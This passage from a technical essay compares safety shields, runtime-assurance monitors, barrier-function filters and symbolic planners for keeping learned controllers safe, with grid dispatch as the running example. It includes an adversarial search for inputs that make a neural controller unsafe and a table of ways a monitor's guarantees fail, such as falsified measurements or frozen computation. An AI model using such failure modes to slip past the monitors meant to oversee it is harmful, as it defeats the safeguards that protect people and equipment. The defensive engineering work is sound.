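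Any safe probabilistic shield therefore has to block some acceptable planners. For their pessimistic shield, Heck and colleagues assume that the planner would have done the worst possible thing on every path it didn't take. The shield is safe, but in their tests it was about as strict as one that allows no risk. They also built shields that begin with only the safest actions and add permissions one at a time, keeping each one only if the worst planner now allowed stays within the limit. In the battery problem, such a shield kept the failure probability at 1% and allowed 79.2% of the planner's actions, compared with 77.1% for a shield that permitted no risk. The gain is small, and the shield uses a lot of memory because it has to store histories. In a drone delivery test, a version that added permissions between episodes used 432 MB and answered about 700 queries per second, whereas the shield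 that permitted no risk used 1.7 MB and answered 2,700. Even 700 queries per second would be ample for dispatch every five minutes.

Another remedy is to make the remaining risk budget part of the state. In *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall, 2025), the planner chooses an action and assigns a new budget to each possible next state. The average of these budgets, weighted by the probability of each state, must not exceed the current budget, and no budget may be smaller than the lowest risk achievable from its state. In the four-step example, the planner starts with a budget of 10%. Taking B uses up all of it, because 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × *q* is at most 0.1 only if *q*, the budget for the surviving case, is zero. The shield then forbids B for the remaining steps.

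Hamel-De le Court and colleagues proved that the total risk stays within the limit both during and after training. The largest problem they tested was a version of Pac-Man with more than 100,000 states. The method adds states and actions to learn about. Learning was slightly slower than without a shield in most tests, and much slower in two where the direct route was too dangerous. *RECREG* (2026) also uses a budget, and guarantees a total risk of at most ε if the risks allowed at individual steps add up to no more than ε. A power grid runs indefinitely, so the risk allowed at each step would have to shrink towards zero.

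Looking further ahead also improves safety, but it lowers the planner's reward. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues, 2026) tests different look-aheads on a choice between two roads, each 100 steps long. One road was safe, while the other earned more but risked entering an unsafe state. With a look-ahead of 75 steps or fewer, the planner took the dangerous road and became unsafe in 40.1% of episodes, the same rate as with no shield. With 100 steps, it took the safe road and never became unsafe, but its average reward fell from 9.57 to 5.12. In a harder task, in which an agent visits checkpoints near a gravity well, raising the look-ahead from 6 to 200 steps cut the share of unsafe episodes from 47.1% to 1.5% and the reward from 24.61 to 1.24.

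All these calculations need probabilities, which engineers often don't have. Brorholt and colleagues estimate them while the planner learns. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) plans for the worst probabilities consistent with the data, so its guarantee holds with a stated level of confidence. *ProSh* (2025) doesn't use an explicit model, but its guarantee depends on how accurately a second learned component estimates risk. That weakens the original argument, because safety again depends on a learned model.

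### Scale and compact shields

Computing the safe region is fast relative to the number of states, but that number can be enormous. A grid with 20 generators, each at one of 15 output levels, has more than 10²³ combinations, even without counting line failures. According to Könighofer and colleagues, current methods handle billions of states, about 10¹⁴ times too few for this grid. Designers can shrink the model by leaving out anything that doesn't affect safety, such as the drone's destination in the delivery example. On a grid, they could leave out fuel prices but would have to keep generator outputs and line flows.

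Another option is to search for a short program that acts as the shield, without listing states. *Synthesizing Efficient and Permissive Programmatic Runtime Shields for Neural Policies* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2024) presents Aegis, a tool that does this for continuous systems. Its shield for a quadcopter fits in a few lines. It computes a safe command, −0.48η − 1.29ω, from the aircraft's angle η and rate of rotation ω. The shield replaces the neural network's command with this safe command only if the two differ by more than 0.59.

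Aegis builds such a shield in three stages. It first nudges the system around its starting point and fits a linear model to the responses. It then looks for a linear controller that keeps this model safe whichever permitted state it starts in, and adjusts the controller whenever it finds a starting state that leads to a violation. Finally, it runs the neural network and the controller together many times to choose the threshold, aiming for no violations and as few unnecessary interventions as possible.

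Shi and colleagues tested Aegis on a quadcopter, a pendulum, a pole balanced on a cart and a simple self-driving car. Without a shield, the neural networks broke a safety rule in 7.6% of runs on average. With Aegis they never did, and neither did they with VRL, an earlier method whose shields evaluate fourth-degree polynomials. Aegis was cheaper and interfered less:

| Average over four systems | Aegis | VRL |
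|---|---|---|
| Extra running time | 5.0% | 10.5% |
| Extra memory | 0.61 MB | 2.66 MB |
| Interventions in 1,000 runs | 384 | 609 |
| Time to build the shield | 65 seconds | 286 seconds |

The time Aegis needed hardly grew with the size of the neural network, which supports the claim that a shield can operate regardless of how the planner works. But the quadcopter settled more slowly with the shield. It took an average of 10.5 steps with the neural network alone, 15.75 with the network and shield together, and 19.3 with the shield's own controller.

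The mathematical check in Aegis covers the linear controller acting on the linear model. It doesn't cover the mixture of network and controller commands that the quadcopter receives, because the threshold comes from trial runs. So the evidence that this mixture is safe is that tests on systems with at most four measured inputs found no violations.

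## The case for enclosing any planner in a monitor: backup controllers and safety filters

Temperatures and voltages vary continuously, so engineers cannot list every state and remove the unsafe ones, which is how they compute a shield. They can instead start with something they already know is safe, such as a simple backup controller, and prove that the monitor always keeps the system in a state from which the backup can recover it. As with a shield, the proof doesn't depend on the planner.

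### A simple controller in reserve

The Simplex architecture pairs an unverified, high-performance controller with a simpler one that engineers have proved safe. Lui Sha described the idea in a 2001 article, *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*. In a dissertation that Sha supervised, Crenshaw (2008) describes it more broadly as a way to combine two algorithms so that a system has the safety of one and the features of the other.

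Sha illustrates the idea with sorting. A fast sorting program may contain errors, but a second program can easily check whether its output is in order. If it isn't, bubble sort, which is slow but simple enough to prove correct, does the job again. Commands to physical equipment are harder to check, because their effects depend on how the equipment responds. Simplex therefore checks where a command would take the system:

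1. Engineers build a backup controller that is simple enough to verify, usually at some cost in performance.
2. They work out its recoverable region, the set of states from which this backup can keep the system safe indefinitely.
3. While the system runs, the high-performance controller proposes commands. The backup takes over if a command could make the system unsafe before the next check, or leave it outside the recoverable region by then.
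4. Once the system is well inside the region again, the monitor can return control.

The recoverable region depends on both the backup and the equipment. In the two-line example, a backup that shifts 10 MW per step from area A to area B after a line failure can recover from 130 MW, the same limit the shield enforces. A backup that shifts only 5 MW per step can recover from at most 115 MW. The monitor would then have to limit the planner to 115 MW, which would raise the cost of the cheapest permitted dispatch from $5,100 to $5,550 an hour.

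Requiring a verified backup rules out many good controllers. *Safe CPS from Unsafe Controllers* (2021) removes this requirement by having the monitor check the backup's commands during operation. In one of its case studies, neural networks provably prevented collisions in groups of simulated F-16 aircraft, even though the networks sometimes produced unsafe commands.

### Runtime assurance in aircraft

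Aerospace engineers use the broader term runtime assurance for mechanisms that pass on a controller's commands while they are safe and change them otherwise. The controller can be a person. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) opens with a student pilot who passed out in a tight turn over Arizona in May 2016. His F-16 fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. Its Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) detected the coming crash, rolled the wings level and pulled up, saving the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

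Like a shield, this kind of monitor has to keep the system out of states that look normal but make a later violation unavoidable. A car two feet from a wall and heading towards it at 100 miles per hour hasn't hit anything yet, but it can't stop in time. If the car can brake at 1 metre per second squared, Hobbs and colleagues' formula for the remaining margin amounts to *h* = 2*d* − *v*², where *d* is the distance to the wall and *v* is the speed towards it. The car can still stop if *h* is at least zero, so 8 metres from the wall it may go no faster than 4 metres per second.

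Engineers can compute such a margin in advance, or the monitor can simulate the backup controller from the current state each time. Computing the margin in advance leaves less work for the monitor but becomes intractable for complex systems. Simulation works better for complex systems and when the model changes, which would help on a grid where lines go in and out of service, but its predictions become less accurate the further ahead they extend.

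If the monitor returns control to the planner as soon as the system is safe, the planner and the backup controller may alternate rapidly and wear out equipment. Auto GCAS therefore continues its manoeuvre until the aircraft is on a collision-free course.

The requirements for Auto GCAS rank doing no harm first and not interfering with the pilot second, both ahead of preventing collisions. This order helped pilots accept the system. One pilot thought a single unnecessary pull-up would probably make pilots switch it off. Researchers had pilots dive towards the ground and pull up when they no longer felt comfortable, to find out when an intervention would feel justified. The designers concluded a manoeuvre would not be a nuisance if it began with less than 1.5 seconds to spare. A dispatch monitor that often blocked harmless plans could lose operators' trust in the same way.

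Hobbs and colleagues agree with the first camp that a monitor's proof need not change when the primary controller, whose commands the monitor checks, changes. But they see runtime assurance as a source of extra confidence, not as a substitute for some confidence in the primary controller. This is a weaker claim than saying that a sound monitor makes any planner safe.

### Barrier functions

Simplex either accepts a command or hands control to the backup. A control barrier function lets the monitor trim the command instead. Engineers choose a function *h* of the state *x* that is zero or positive on a safe set and negative outside it, so *h* measures the remaining margin. The monitor, often called a safety filter, permits a command only if

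dh/dt ≥ −αh

where α is a positive constant. The margin may shrink, but its permitted rate of decrease falls as the margin does. If α is 0.2 per minute, a margin of 10 may shrink by 2 per minute, while a margin of 1 may shrink by only 0.2.

A short calculation shows why the system stays in the safe set. The derivative of *e*^(α*t*)*h* is *e*^(α*t*)(d*h*/d*t* + α*h*), which the condition keeps at zero or above. The product therefore never falls below its starting value, *h*(0), so

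h(t) ≥ h(0)e^(−αt)

If *h* starts at zero or above, it stays there. If a disturbance makes *h* negative, the same inequality forces it back towards zero.

For every state in the safe set, the equipment must also be able to carry out at least one command that satisfies the condition. Distance alone would be a poor choice of *h* for the car, because a fast car near the wall cannot brake hard enough to satisfy the condition.

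The filter then chooses among the permitted commands with a small optimisation, in which *u*_des is the command the planner wants:

minimise (u − u_des)²

subject to dh/dt ≥ −αh, with u within the equipment's range

The filter sends the planner's command unchanged if it meets the condition, and otherwise sends the nearest command that does. Hobbs and colleagues note that these filters avoid rapid switching because they adjust commands smoothly, although they generally need more computation than a switch.

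Suppose an overhead conductor must stay at or below 80 °C. At temperature *T*, it cools at 0.1(*T* − 20) °C per minute, and the current heats it at *u* °C per minute:

dT/dt = u − 0.1(T − 20)

The margin is *h* = 80 − *T*, so d*h*/d*t* = 0.1(*T* − 20) − *u*. With α = 0.2, the condition is

0.1(T − 20) − u ≥ −0.2(80 − T)

which simplifies to *u* ≤ 14 − 0.1*T*.

At 70 °C, this caps *u* at 7. If the planner's dispatch would heat the conductor at 9 °C per minute, the filter cuts that to 7. Heating rises with the square of the current, so the filter has to reduce the current by about 12%. At 80 °C the cap is 6, which equals the rate of cooling, so the temperature cannot rise above 80 °C. Without the filter, heating at 9 °C per minute would take the conductor from 70 to 80 °C in about three minutes, and it would keep warming toward 110 °C. With the filter, the conductor reaches 76.3 °C after five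 minutes and 78.6 °C after ten.

The constant α determines how early the filter acts. With α = 0.1, the cap is 6 at every temperature, so the filter would restrict even a cold conductor. With α = 1, the cap at 70 °C is 15, and the filter would allow a request for 9 until the conductor was much closer to its limit. A larger α gives the planner more freedom but leaves less time to correct a mistake.

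### Predictive safety filters

Finding a suitable *h* can be difficult for a large system. In *Safe exploration of nonlinear dynamical systems*, Wabersich and Zeilinger (2018) avoid this problem by having the filter make a new backup plan at every step. Engineers need to supply only a model and a possibly small set of states in which a known controller can keep the system safe.

At each step, the filter searches for a sequence of *N* commands whose first command is as close as possible to the planner's. Every command and every predicted state must stay within the limits, and the last state must lie in the known safe set. If the filter finds such a sequence, it sends the first command. This is the planner's own command whenever a safe sequence can start with it.

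If the filter can't find a full-length plan, it still has the last valid one. The system has carried out that plan's first command, and the remaining commands still lead to the safe set. The filter follows them, or another plan of the same shorter length that stays closer to what the planner proposed, while it keeps searching for a new full-length plan. If it never finds one, the system reaches the safe set and the known controller takes over.

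A predictive filter can be less restrictive than a barrier filter. Suppose each command to the conductor lasts two minutes, and the known safe set contains all temperatures up to 80 °C, because heating at 6 keeps the conductor within that set. Starting from 70 °C, two minutes of heating at 9 brings the conductor to about 77 °C. The predictive filter accepts this because a later cut to 6 would still keep the conductor within its limit. The barrier filter with α = 0.2 would have cut the heating to 7 immediately. If the planner outputs 9 again, the predicted temperature is 83 °C, so the predictive filter reduces the heating to about 7.2.

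A real system won't follow the predictions exactly. Wabersich and Zeilinger allow for this by tightening the limits more at each later step of the plan. At step *i*, they tighten them by the fraction

ε_i = ε(1 − ρ^(i/2)) / (1 − √ρ)

ε sets the size of the tightening, and ρ, a number between 0 and 1, describes how quickly feedback can bring the system back to its planned path. A smaller ρ means faster correction and less tightening. The paper's test used an ε of 0.02 and a ρ of 0.99, which makes the limits 38% tighter by the twentieth step. The filter also keeps its plans in regions where the model is accurate enough.

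The system provably stays within its limits at all times with at least a chosen probability, provided that a valid plan exists at the start and the model's errors stay within a known bound with that probability. For any amount of tightening, the proof works if the error bound is small enough, but engineers still have to show that their model meets that bound.

Wabersich and Zeilinger tested the filter on a simulated pendulum that had to learn to swing up to 180° without going past 185°. At first, the learned model had data only from near the bottom of the swing. The learner succeeded after eight attempts, or 30 seconds of motion, and never broke a limit. The filter intervened less often as the model improved. Without the filter, the learner broke the limits.

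Wabersich and Zeilinger (2021) point out in *Predictive control barrier functions* that even small deviations from the model can make such a filter fail. They add a second optimisation, which always has a solution because it may exceed some limits at a penalty. It gradually steers the system back to states where the original filter works. The system can violate its limits on the way, so the method helps it recover but does not guarantee that it stays within them.

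### A neural controller on a microgrid

*A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture with Application to Microgrids* (Damare, Roy and colleagues, 2022) combines Simplex with a barrier function to supervise a neural network in a simulated microgrid. A microgrid is a small electricity system that can run connected to the main grid or on its own (islanded). The simulated one had solar panels, a diesel generator and a battery. The neural network regulated the voltage at the solar panels' inverter, which converts their output to alternating current. The safety property required one component of this voltage to stay within 3% of 480 volts.

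The neural network acts as a controller, issuing a command every 3.2 milliseconds, whereas a dispatch planner has minutes. The network's backup is a droop controller, a conventional design that adjusts voltage and frequency in proportion to changes in reactive and active power, respectively. The network and its backup take the same two current measurements as inputs.

The network has four hidden layers of 128 neurons each. Damare and colleagues trained it by reinforcement learning on a million simulated steps, which took about two hours. The reward was 100 points when the voltage was within a small tolerance of its target, and the penalty was 1,000 points for any command that would make the backup take over. Otherwise, the penalty was proportional to the square of the voltage error. The monitor's rule therefore helped train the controller, although the safety proof doesn't depend on the training.

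#### Deriving the switching rule

The derivation starts with a barrier certificate, a function *h* that proves the backup controller safe. It is negative in unsafe states and zero or positive elsewhere, and it satisfies a general form of the barrier condition when the backup is in control. Damare and colleagues find one by starting with a set of states from which the backup is known to return the voltage to its target, then using an optimisation program to expand this set within the voltage limits. The resulting polynomials have 41 to 92 terms, depending on which energy sources are connected.

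The monitor must then predict whether *h* will still be positive after the neural network's next command. Let η be the time between commands. The monitor estimates the future value with a Taylor polynomial, which uses the present value of *h* and its first *n* derivatives:

ĥ(x, u) = h(x) + h′η + h″η²/2 + … + h⁽ⁿ⁾ηⁿ/n!

The derivatives follow from the microgrid's equations and the proposed command *u*. The error in this estimate is at most λ(*u*), the largest value that |h⁽ⁿ⁺¹⁾|ηⁿ⁺¹/(n+1)! can take within the normal operating range. The backup takes over if

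ĥ(x, u) − λ(u) ≤ 0

The error bound holds only within the operating range, so the backup also takes over if any voltage or current could leave its range before the next command.

If neither condition applies, the state stays in range and *h* is still positive at the end of the period, so the backup can recover the system. The published proof uses the estimate for the end of the period as a lower bound for the whole period. Strictly, this also requires that *h* not fall below zero and rise back above it within those 3.2 milliseconds. The rule takes little computation because the monitor only evaluates polynomials, whereas an earlier method had to calculate every state the system could reach in the next period.

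The monitor returns control to the neural network when *h* would stay positive for about *m* more periods at its present rate of change and the state is far enough inside its operating range. Damare and colleagues tried values of *m* from 2 to 4. The choice of *m* affects how often control switches but not safety, because the monitor still checks every command.

#### Performance and early switching

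The tests ran on RTDS, a detailed real-time simulator used in the power industry. Damare and colleagues compared the neural network with the backup from the same 100 starting states in each of three configurations:

| Energy sources | Time to reach target voltage, neural network / backup | Average error afterwards, neural network / backup |
|---|---|---|
| Solar, connected to the main grid | 67.5 / 102.3 ms | 0.11 / 0.42 V |
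| Solar and diesel, islanded | 76.8 / 108.8 ms | 0.13 / 0.51 V |
| Solar, diesel and battery, islanded | 81.1 / 115.7 ms | 0.15 / 0.58 V |

The neural network reached the target about 30% sooner and then stayed closer to it. The monitor never had to switch to the backup in these runs. The network also kept the voltage within its tolerance when the diesel generator and battery disconnected during a run. A network trained for one configuration was less accurate in another, with average errors 2.4 or 4.7 times as large.

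To see whether the monitor would switch too early, Damare and colleagues replaced the neural network with a controller that kept raising the voltage. Over 100 runs, the backup took over after an average of 127.4 steps, while a violation would have occurred after 130.2. The monitor therefore acted about 9 milliseconds before the violation, when the voltage was 0.46% below its upper limit. In the conference version of the paper, they also derived a switching rule from a neural-network barrier certificate that an optimisation program had verified. That rule acted about two steps before a violation instead of three.

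#### Adversarial inputs

The neural network performed well on average but still made some dangerous mistakes. Damare and colleagues used an attack algorithm to search for slightly altered states in which the network would issue an unsafe command. Starting from 100,000 states, they found eight such cases in the first configuration, six in the second and five in the third. In every case, the network alone violated the voltage limit, while the system with the monitor stayed safe. The backup then returned control to the network after an average of 7 to 19 steps, or at most about 0.06 seconds.

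This is good evidence for the first camp, because ordinary testing could easily miss mistakes this rare. But the tests started the system in the altered states, so the monitor had correct information about them. The tests did not cover an attacker who could falsify the monitor's measurements.

Damare and colleagues also retrained the neural network while the backup was in control. With *m* set to 3 or 4, the retrained network no longer failed in any of the cases they had found, and it reached its target slightly faster in ordinary runs. With *m* set to 2, it still failed in some of those cases. They did not report searching again for dangerous states after retraining, so the network may have had others.

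#### Approximate models

The safety proof used a simplified microgrid model that left out the behaviour of the transmission lines. The model's voltages differed from those in RTDS by an average of 0.04% to 0.12%, and by at most 0.21%. These differences are small compared with the 3% tolerance, but the original proof did not account for them.

The later paper *A Barrier Certificate-Based Simplex Architecture for Systems With Approximate and Hybrid Dynamics* (Damare and colleagues, 2025) extends the proof to models with a known error bound. It also covers systems that switch modes, such as a battery going from discharging to charging, which the earlier experiments had excluded. On a complex model of a real microgrid, the system remained safe under adversarial attacks, and the backup still took over only a few control periods before a violation would have occurred.

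### What the proofs assume

These proofs hold for any planner, but they rely on assumptions about the equipment, the sensors and the computer that runs the monitor. The conductor example shows how each assumption can fail. In the first four cases below, the planner keeps issuing commands that would cause more heating than the filter allows.

| Assumption | Example of a failure | Result |
|---|---|---|
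| The model's error is within a known bound | Still air reduces the cooling coefficient from 0.1 to 0.08 | The conductor settles near 87 °C |
| Measurements are correct | The sensor reads 4 °C too low | The conductor settles at 82 °C |
| The controls are strong enough | Operators can't reduce heating below 7 °C per minute | The temperature rises towards 90 °C |
| Computation finishes in time | The filter allows 7 at 70 °C, then freezes | The conductor passes 80 °C after about seven minutes |
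| The fallback is safe | The monitor disconnects the hot line | Its power moves to other lines and may overload them |

Engineers can allow for a bounded model error by leaving an extra margin, for example by using the lowest cooling rate they expect on a still day. Equipment failures are harder to allow for because they can change how the whole system behaves. Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha warn in *RSimplex* that an original Simplex design may not work after a physical failure, and they propose a version for such cases. On a grid, the monitor would need a model that covers failed lines and generators.

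Bad measurements can make a protective action dangerous. With a faulty navigation system, Auto GCAS could roll the aircraft upside down and pull it towards the ground. Auto GCAS therefore does not start a manoeuvre if it detects a failure in a subsystem it relies on, and leaves the pilot in control. A grid monitor that switched itself off in the same way would leave a learned planner unchecked.

The controls must be strong enough throughout the safe set, including after any failure the proof covers. The barrier filter for the conductor assumes that heating can fall immediately, but generators change output slowly. A realistic safe set would have to exclude temperatures from which the conductor would overheat before the generators could adjust, just as the car's safe set excludes speeds at which it couldn't stop in time.

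In the microgrid tests, the neural network ran on a computer outside the campus, and its commands took 4.34 milliseconds to arrive, longer than the 3.2 milliseconds between steps. The switching rule ran inside the simulator, where it could compare each late command with the current state. A monitor with the same delay would have checked commands against an old state.

Finally, engineers have to check the fallback against the whole system, including limits that the monitor was not designed to enforce. A protective action must have no unacceptable effect elsewhere, a property that Hobbs and colleagues call innocuity. Auto GCAS, for instance, must not start a recovery during landing or aerial refuelling.

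## The case for leaving the final decision to a symbolic planner

A monitor can keep a planner's commands within limits, but it cannot show why the planner chose a particular plan or that no better one exists. People who want a symbolic planner to make the final decision therefore require the planner itself to decide from a model, constraints and an objective that engineers can read, and they allow learned models only to assist it.

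*Can LLM-Reasoning Models Replace Classical Planning?* (2025) argues that symbolic planners can produce provably correct plans for well-defined problems, whereas a language model's output needs an outside check in all but trivial cases. The paper favours combining the two, using the language model for common sense and the symbolic solver for reliability.

### Plans made of actions

Some grid decisions involve a sequence of steps, such as taking a line out of service for repair. For these, a symbolic planner needs a goal, a set of actions and a list of facts about the starting state. Each action has preconditions, which must hold before it, and effects, which hold after it. In a simplified repair task, a crew opens the line's circuit breaker, then opens a disconnector (a switch that must not interrupt a current), and then connects the line to earth. An open breaker is a precondition for opening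 the disconnector, and an open disconnector is a precondition for earthing the line.

A planner is sound if every plan it returns is valid, meaning that each action's preconditions hold when the action begins and the goal holds at the end. It is complete if it finds a plan whenever one exists, and optimal if no valid plan is better, by the chosen measure, than the one it returns. Soundness alone is worth little, because a planner that never returns a plan is also sound.

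Soundness is also the easiest of these guarantees to get by other means, because an independent program can check a finished plan. *Language Model as Planner and Formalizer under Constraints* (2025) describes one such validator, VAL, which goes through the plan in order, checks whether each action's preconditions hold, and then compares the resulting state with the goal. For example, VAL rejects a plan that earths the line before opening the disconnector.

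A validator can have bugs too, but it is much simpler than a planner and so easier to inspect. *Formal Semantics and Formally Verified Validation for Temporal Planning* (2022) removes most of the remaining doubt for plans whose actions take time. It defines a valid plan in the logic of Isabelle/HOL, a program for checking mathematical proofs, and proves that a validator implements this definition correctly. *Formally Verified SAT-Based AI Planning* (2020) uses Isabelle/HOL to verify an entire planner. A small kernel checks every theorem in Isabelle, so a bug elsewhere in Isabelle can cause an error message but not a false theorem.

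A validator can check plans from any source, so soundness alone is no reason to prefer a symbolic planner. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) tested language models on 360 new planning tasks and used the validator VAL to discard invalid plans. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245 tasks, and the best symbolic planner, Scorpion Maidu, solved 234. With random strings in place of all the meaningful names, Gemini still solved 231. Some of the language models' valid plans had more than 200 steps, but the models used far more computing power than the symbolic planners.

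Completeness and optimality are harder to replace. The tests accepted any valid plan, and Corrêa and colleagues know of no purely generative method that guarantees an optimal one. In practice, completeness also depends on the planner having enough time and memory. With 30 minutes and 8 GiB of memory per task, Scorpion Maidu left 126 of the 360 tasks unsolved. But when a complete planner finishes its search without finding a plan, engineers know none exists. *Formally Verified Certification of Unsolvability of Temporal Planning Problems* (2025) extends machine-checked certificates to that conclusion.

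### Dispatch as an optimisation

In economic dispatch, the planner chooses quantities instead of a sequence of actions. Let *p*ᵢ be the power produced at location *i*, *d*ᵢ the demand there and *c*ᵢ the cost of producing one megawatt-hour. Security-constrained economic dispatch minimises the total cost per hour, Σ *c*ᵢ*p*ᵢ, subject to these constraints:

| Constraint | Formula |
|---|---|
| Power balance | Σ pᵢ = Σ dᵢ |
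| Generator limits | 0 ≤ pᵢ ≤ Pᵢ |
| Ramp limits | −Rᵢ ≤ pᵢ − pᵢ⁰ ≤ Rᵢ |
| Line limits | −Fₗ ≤ Σ Φₗᵢ(pᵢ − dᵢ) ≤ Fₗ for every line *l* |
| N-1 limits | −Eₗ ≤ Σ Φₗᵢᵏ(pᵢ − dᵢ) ≤ Eₗ for every failure *k* and every remaining line *l* |

*P*ᵢ is the generator's maximum output, *p*ᵢ⁰ is its present output and *R*ᵢ is the most its output can change before the next round. *F*ₗ is the line's normal limit, and *E*ₗ is its limit after a failure. The shift factor Φₗᵢ is the flow that one more megawatt produced at *i* adds to line *l*. In the two-line example, the shift factor for area A is 0.5 while both lines work and 1 after one fails, so each failure *k* needs its own shift factors, Φₗᵢᵏ. A large grid may have thousands of possible failures. *Fast and Certified Bounding of Security-Constrained DCOPF via Interval Bound Propagation* (Tekeler, Chevalier and colleagues, 2025) saves time by updating the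 original factors for each failure instead of recalculating them.

The N-1 limits come in two forms. *AT-SKM-Net* (2026) uses the preventive form, in which one set of generator outputs must satisfy the limits after every line failure. *Self-Supervised Learning of Parametric Approximation for Security-Constrained DC-OPF* (2026) uses the corrective form, in which the program also computes a new set of outputs for each failure. The corrective form is cheaper, but it depends on generators responding as planned.

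In the two-line example, each megawatt that comes from A instead of B saves $30 an hour, so the cheapest permitted dispatch has the largest permitted transfer.

| Rule in the dispatch program | Largest transfer | Cost per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Lines within their limits now | 180 MW | $3,600 |
| Safe after a failure if output shifts in time | 130 MW | $5,100 |
| Safe after a failure without any response | 100 MW | $6,000 |

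The shield enforces the 130 MW limit. Doing without the generators' response costs another $900 an hour. An engineer who doubts that the generators will respond in time can see this price, decide whether the extra safety is worth it, and change one constraint.

### Dual values and proofs of infeasibility

A dispatch program can also prove that its answer is the cheapest. In the two-line example, any dispatch that meets the demand with *a* MW from A and *b* MW from B costs

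20a + 50b = 50(a + b) − 30a = 9,000 − 30a

If *a* cannot exceed 130, the cost is at least 9,000 − 30 × 130, or $5,100. The multipliers 50 and 30 are the dual values of the demand and the transfer limit. One more megawatt of demand in B would cost $50 an hour, and one more megawatt of permitted transfer would save $30. Anyone can repeat this calculation to confirm that no permitted dispatch is cheaper, without having to trust the program.

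Imperfect dual values are also useful because, as Klamkin, Tanneau and Van Hentenryck (2025) explain in *Self-Certifying Primal-Dual Optimization Proxies for Large-Scale Batch Economic Dispatch*, any dual values that satisfy certain linear conditions give a valid lower bound on the cost. Here the value for demand must be at most 50, and at most 20 after subtracting the value for the transfer limit. Values of 49 and 29, for example, give a lower bound of 49 × 180 − 29 × 130, or $5,050. A dispatch with *a* at 125 MW costs $5,250, so it is provably at most $200 above the lowest possible cost. The true excess is $150. The $200 difference between the dispatch's cost and the lower bound is called the duality gap.

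A similar calculation can prove that no dispatch is possible. Suppose one line is out for a long repair, which limits *a* to 100 MW, and a fault limits the generator in B to 70 MW. Together they can supply at most 170 MW, but demand is 180 MW. The operator knows that further searching is pointless, that at least 10 MW is missing, and which two limits are responsible. The operator can then find another source of power, use the line's emergency rating for up to 15 minutes, or disconnect some customers. By contrast, when Malik's monitor finds no acceptable action on its short list, an operator can't tell whether the grid has no safe action or the list omits one.

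Exact solutions can take a long time on large grids with thousands of possible failures. Tekeler and colleagues therefore pass whole ranges of generator output and demand through the equations to quickly bound the market surplus, which is the value of the electricity to customers minus production costs and penalties for broken limits. If even the upper bound is negative, they can rule the case out without solving it. On small grids the bounds were within 4% of the optimum on average, and the method also worked on a grid with 8,316 buses, the points where lines, generators and customers connect.

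### When the equations leave something out

These proofs apply to the dispatch model, which simplifies the grid. Its linear equations leave out reactive power and assume that lines lose no power, voltages stay at their standard level and voltage phase angles differ little between neighbouring buses. A dispatch program that uses these equations cannot detect a voltage collapse, because voltage isn't one of its variables.

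The simplification also affects ordinary operation. Baker's *Solutions of DC OPF are Never AC Feasible* (2019) proves that solutions of the linear model never satisfy the full equations for alternating current, even after an adjustment for losses. Operators adjust the dispatch until it satisfies them, so a proof about the original dispatch does not cover the one that runs.

*Quantifying the Cost of Restoring AC Feasibility* (Johnson and Shin, 2026) estimates how much adjustment is necessary. On standard test grids, even the smallest adjustment it found involved generators with an average of 15.6% of total capacity and raised costs by 1.10%. Adjustments may cost more in practice because the calculation allowed voltages and reactive power to change freely.

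Solving the full equations from the start would avoid this step, and computers are becoming fast enough. Johnson and Shin cite a solver that took about 16 seconds on a graphics processor for a grid with 78,484 buses, compared with 390 seconds on an ordinary processor. But the full equations are non-convex, so a solver may stop at a dispatch that is cheaper than all similar ones but not the cheapest overall. If it finds no dispatch, that doesn't prove that none exists.

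Engineers can recover part of the proof by replacing the full equations with looser, convex conditions that every real dispatch satisfies. The lowest cost under these conditions is a lower bound on the true cost, and if no dispatch satisfies the looser conditions, none satisfies the full equations. The relaxed solutions still need adjustment before use. In Johnson and Shin's tests, this meant adjusting generators with about 17% of capacity, although the added cost was lower than for the linear model.

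Even a limit that appears in the model may not be absolute. US market software typically lets a dispatch exceed a line limit at a penalty price, according to Chen, Tanneau and Van Hentenryck (2023), in *End-to-End Feasible Optimization Proxies for Large-Scale Economic Dispatch*. They use prices based on those of MISO, the grid operator for much of the central United States:

| Shortfall or violation | Penalty per MW |
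|---|---|
| Missing reserves | $1,100 |
| Line overload | $1,500 |
| Unserved demand | $3,500 |

In the two-line example, exceeding the transfer limit saves only $30 per megawatt, so a $1,500 penalty is enough to enforce the limit. Suppose that on a larger grid, moving one megawatt of production costs $30 an hour and relieves an overloaded line by only 0.01 MW. Removing one megawatt of overload would then cost $3,000, so the program would leave the line overloaded and correctly report the dispatch as optimal. If demand can also go unserved at a penalty, the program always finds an answer and never proves infeasibility, so operators have to check the result for penalties.

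People can read the penalty weights in a symbolic planner, so they can at least see what it will sacrifice first and object to that choice. With a learned planner, they would have to infer its priorities from its behaviour.

### The Remote Agent deadlock

The software that carries out a symbolic planner's plan can also fail, even when the plan is good. In May 1999, NASA gave control of its Deep Space 1 spacecraft to Remote Agent, a program with a symbolic planner, an executive that turned plans into commands and a component that diagnosed faults. The program worked smoothly for about 20 hours and achieved 70% of the experiment's objectives. Then engineers noticed that a command had not taken effect as expected. Two processes in the executive had deadlocked, each waiting for an event that only the other could provide.

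The cause was an error that only rare timing could trigger, as Havelund, Lowry and colleagues explain in *Formal Analysis of the Remote Agent Before and After Flight*. Two years earlier, researchers had found the same kind of error in another part of the executive. There, a background process checked for new events and went to sleep if it found none, so it missed any event that arrived after the check but before it fell asleep. The researchers had suggested preventing interruptions between the two steps, but the code that failed in flight lacked this protection.

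They had found the earlier error with a model checker, a program that explores every possible order of events in a simplified version of the software. Ordinary testing was much less likely to find it. The flight error did not appear in more than 300 hours of system tests. In *Remote Agent Experiment Meets All Objectives*, JPL, the NASA laboratory that ran the mission, puts the number of test runs on Earth at about 3,000.

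Remote Agent is therefore good evidence for exhaustive checking, but it also shows how narrow the guarantee can be. The simplified model took about 12 person-weeks to build and covered only some of the executive's core services. Similarly, a proof that a grid dispatch is optimal doesn't cover the software that sends it to power stations.

The spacecraft was never at much risk, because ground controllers or the on-board fault protection could switch off Remote Agent with a single command, much like a monitor with a fallback. Engineers found the cause the same day, and a new six-hour run that Friday completed the remaining objectives.

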